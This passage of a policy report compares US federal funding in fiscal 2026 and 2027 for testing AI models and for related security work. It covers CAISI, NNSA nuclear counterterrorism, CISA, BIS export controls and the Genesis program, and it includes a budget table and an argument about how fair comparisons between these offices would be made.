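The best-documented expertise is at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. Its program for nuclear counterterrorism and incident response received $531.5 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $685.6 million for fiscal 2027. The program's scientists study how to recognize and disable nuclear devices, including improvised ones. An evaluator needs this knowledge to judge whether a chatbot's answer about a bomb is dangerous or merely wrong. The Energy Department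 warned in its request that adversaries could use AI to lower the barriers to nuclear proliferation and to conceal their work. Its description of the nonproliferation programs gives no amount for testing AI models, so the cost could be a few salaries or a few million dollars.

The House committee would cut total funding for NNSA's nonproliferation account, which includes counterterrorism, from $2,367 million to $2,085 million. The administration had requested a slight increase. The cut could make it harder for the laboratories to lend specialists to CAISI, even if the center's own budget grew.

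The Pentagon's largest known project related to biological risk is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a joint effort with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, described it as the anchor of the Defense Department's contribution to Genesis. Its cost is unclear, as is whether it involves testing AI models. The AI Action Plan assigned DARPA a program on interpretability and control. No separate figure for that program has emerged, but it would be a small part of the $203 billion for military research and testing in the Senate draft. A summary of the AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 spending laws, published by Mondaq (2026), lists $40 million for defense cooperation with Australia and Britain on AI, submarines, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons, but no money for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

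The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Homeland Security's main cyber office, has been losing staff and money. It helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, so it would have to deal with attacks that AI makes easier. In April 2026 it had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The administration proposed cutting its budget by $707 million in one document and by about $360 million in another, and MeriTalk could not explain the difference. The White House said it wanted CISA to return to its core mission and accused the agency of censorship. At that point Congress still had not passed a full-year fiscal 2026 budget for Homeland Security.

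Some of the most relevant testing may be secret. The government publishes only totals for intelligence spending, so no public budget shows what the National Security Agency spends on examining AI models. The lack of a published figure for the weapons agencies is therefore only weak evidence that they spend nothing.

The table puts these amounts together, in millions of dollars. The Senate figures come from drafts on which the committee never voted.

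| Purpose | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | House committee bill or Senate draft, fiscal 2027 | Share spent on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to 10 (enacted) | 28.0 | Unclear | All |
| NSF research on AI | Not stated | 655.2 | Not stated | All, by NSF's count |
| Energy Department's AI and Quantum office | None | 1,200 | House: none. Senate: up to 467.8 for Genesis in three offices | Most |
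| Energy Department's first Genesis rounds | 613 (announced, mostly from existing funds) | Not applicable | Not applicable | All, as a tool for science |
| Genesis pledge by all agencies, over 5,000 in total | Over 200 from Defense (pledged) | Over 1,300 from Defense (pledged) | Unclear | Most, as a tool for science |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure | Not stated | 46,000, through reconciliation | Unclear | All |
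| Export-control bureau (BIS) | 235 (enacted) | 450 | Senate: 414.2 | Not reported |
| Nuclear counterterrorism and incident response | 531.5 (enacted) | 685.6 | Unclear | Not reported |
| All NNSA nonproliferation, including the row above | 2,367 (enacted) | 2,389.6 | House: 2,085 | Not reported |
| National Institutes of Health data science office | 135 (enacted) | Unclear | Unclear | Not reported |
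| Cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Stopgap funding as of April 2026 | Cut of 360 or 707 | Unclear | Not reported |
| Intelligence agencies' AI testing | Classified | Classified | Classified | Classified |

None of the fiscal 2027 amounts is law. On 3 December, eight days before the stopgap was due to expire, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began moving a bill that could combine another stopgap with the annual defense policy bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The White House had asked for a stopgap lasting until 31 March, with exceptions for its most urgent needs. Among these exceptions, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, highlights $5 billion for Golden Dome, more than $20 billion for submarines and $2 billion for NASA's Moon program, and CBS News adds a provision on hemp. Neither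 account mentions AI testing, Genesis or export controls, though both describe only part of the White House's list.

### What a fair comparison would be

The $46 billion request is more than 1,600 times the request for CAISI, but that ratio is a poor measure of whether the center has enough money. Data centers need expensive equipment, while a testing office mainly needs skilled people, some computing time and access to the models, which developers provide for free. Giving CAISI even 1 percent of the Pentagon's request, or $460 million, would leave it with far more money than it could spend well in a year. Most of the large figures are also requests or pledges, so comparing them with an enacted ceiling exaggerates the gap.

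A fairer comparison for CAISI uses same-year enacted budgets of offices that also depend on specialist staff. BIS is the closest match because it is in the same department and spending bill. It had more than 20 times CAISI's budget in fiscal 2026, though it had to cover every controlled technology. The administration's request would have raised BIS's budget by 91 percent and CAISI's by about 155 percent.

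NNSA requested $577.1 million for salaries and related expenses to support 1,992 federal employees, or about $290,000 each. At that rate, CAISI's current $11.0 million would support about 38 people and $28.0 million would support about 97, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. Those are reasonable sizes for a young specialist office, but 38 people would be stretched if they had to test every leading American and Chinese model for several kinds of weapon. The comparison is also somewhat generous to CAISI, because NNSA's federal employees mostly supervise about 60,000 contractor employees who do the technical work.

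Computing still matters for the largest models, and the Energy Department's supercomputers could help with that more than a larger appropriation for CAISI. One percent of the $1.2 billion requested for the machines is $12 million, slightly more than CAISI's entire current budget. The department has described them as tools for scientific discovery and has not promised CAISI any time on them.

Another useful measure would be the share of each AI program's budget spent on checking its own systems. Under Genesis, for example, the Defense Department and NNSA plan to use AI agents in designing, testing and certifying parts for nuclear and conventional weapons. An engineer would expect such a program to budget a good deal for finding out how the agents fail. The agencies may well have done so, but they have published no figure. Congress would learn more about their attention to AI risk from that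 figure than from any comparison of funding for CAISI and a data center.
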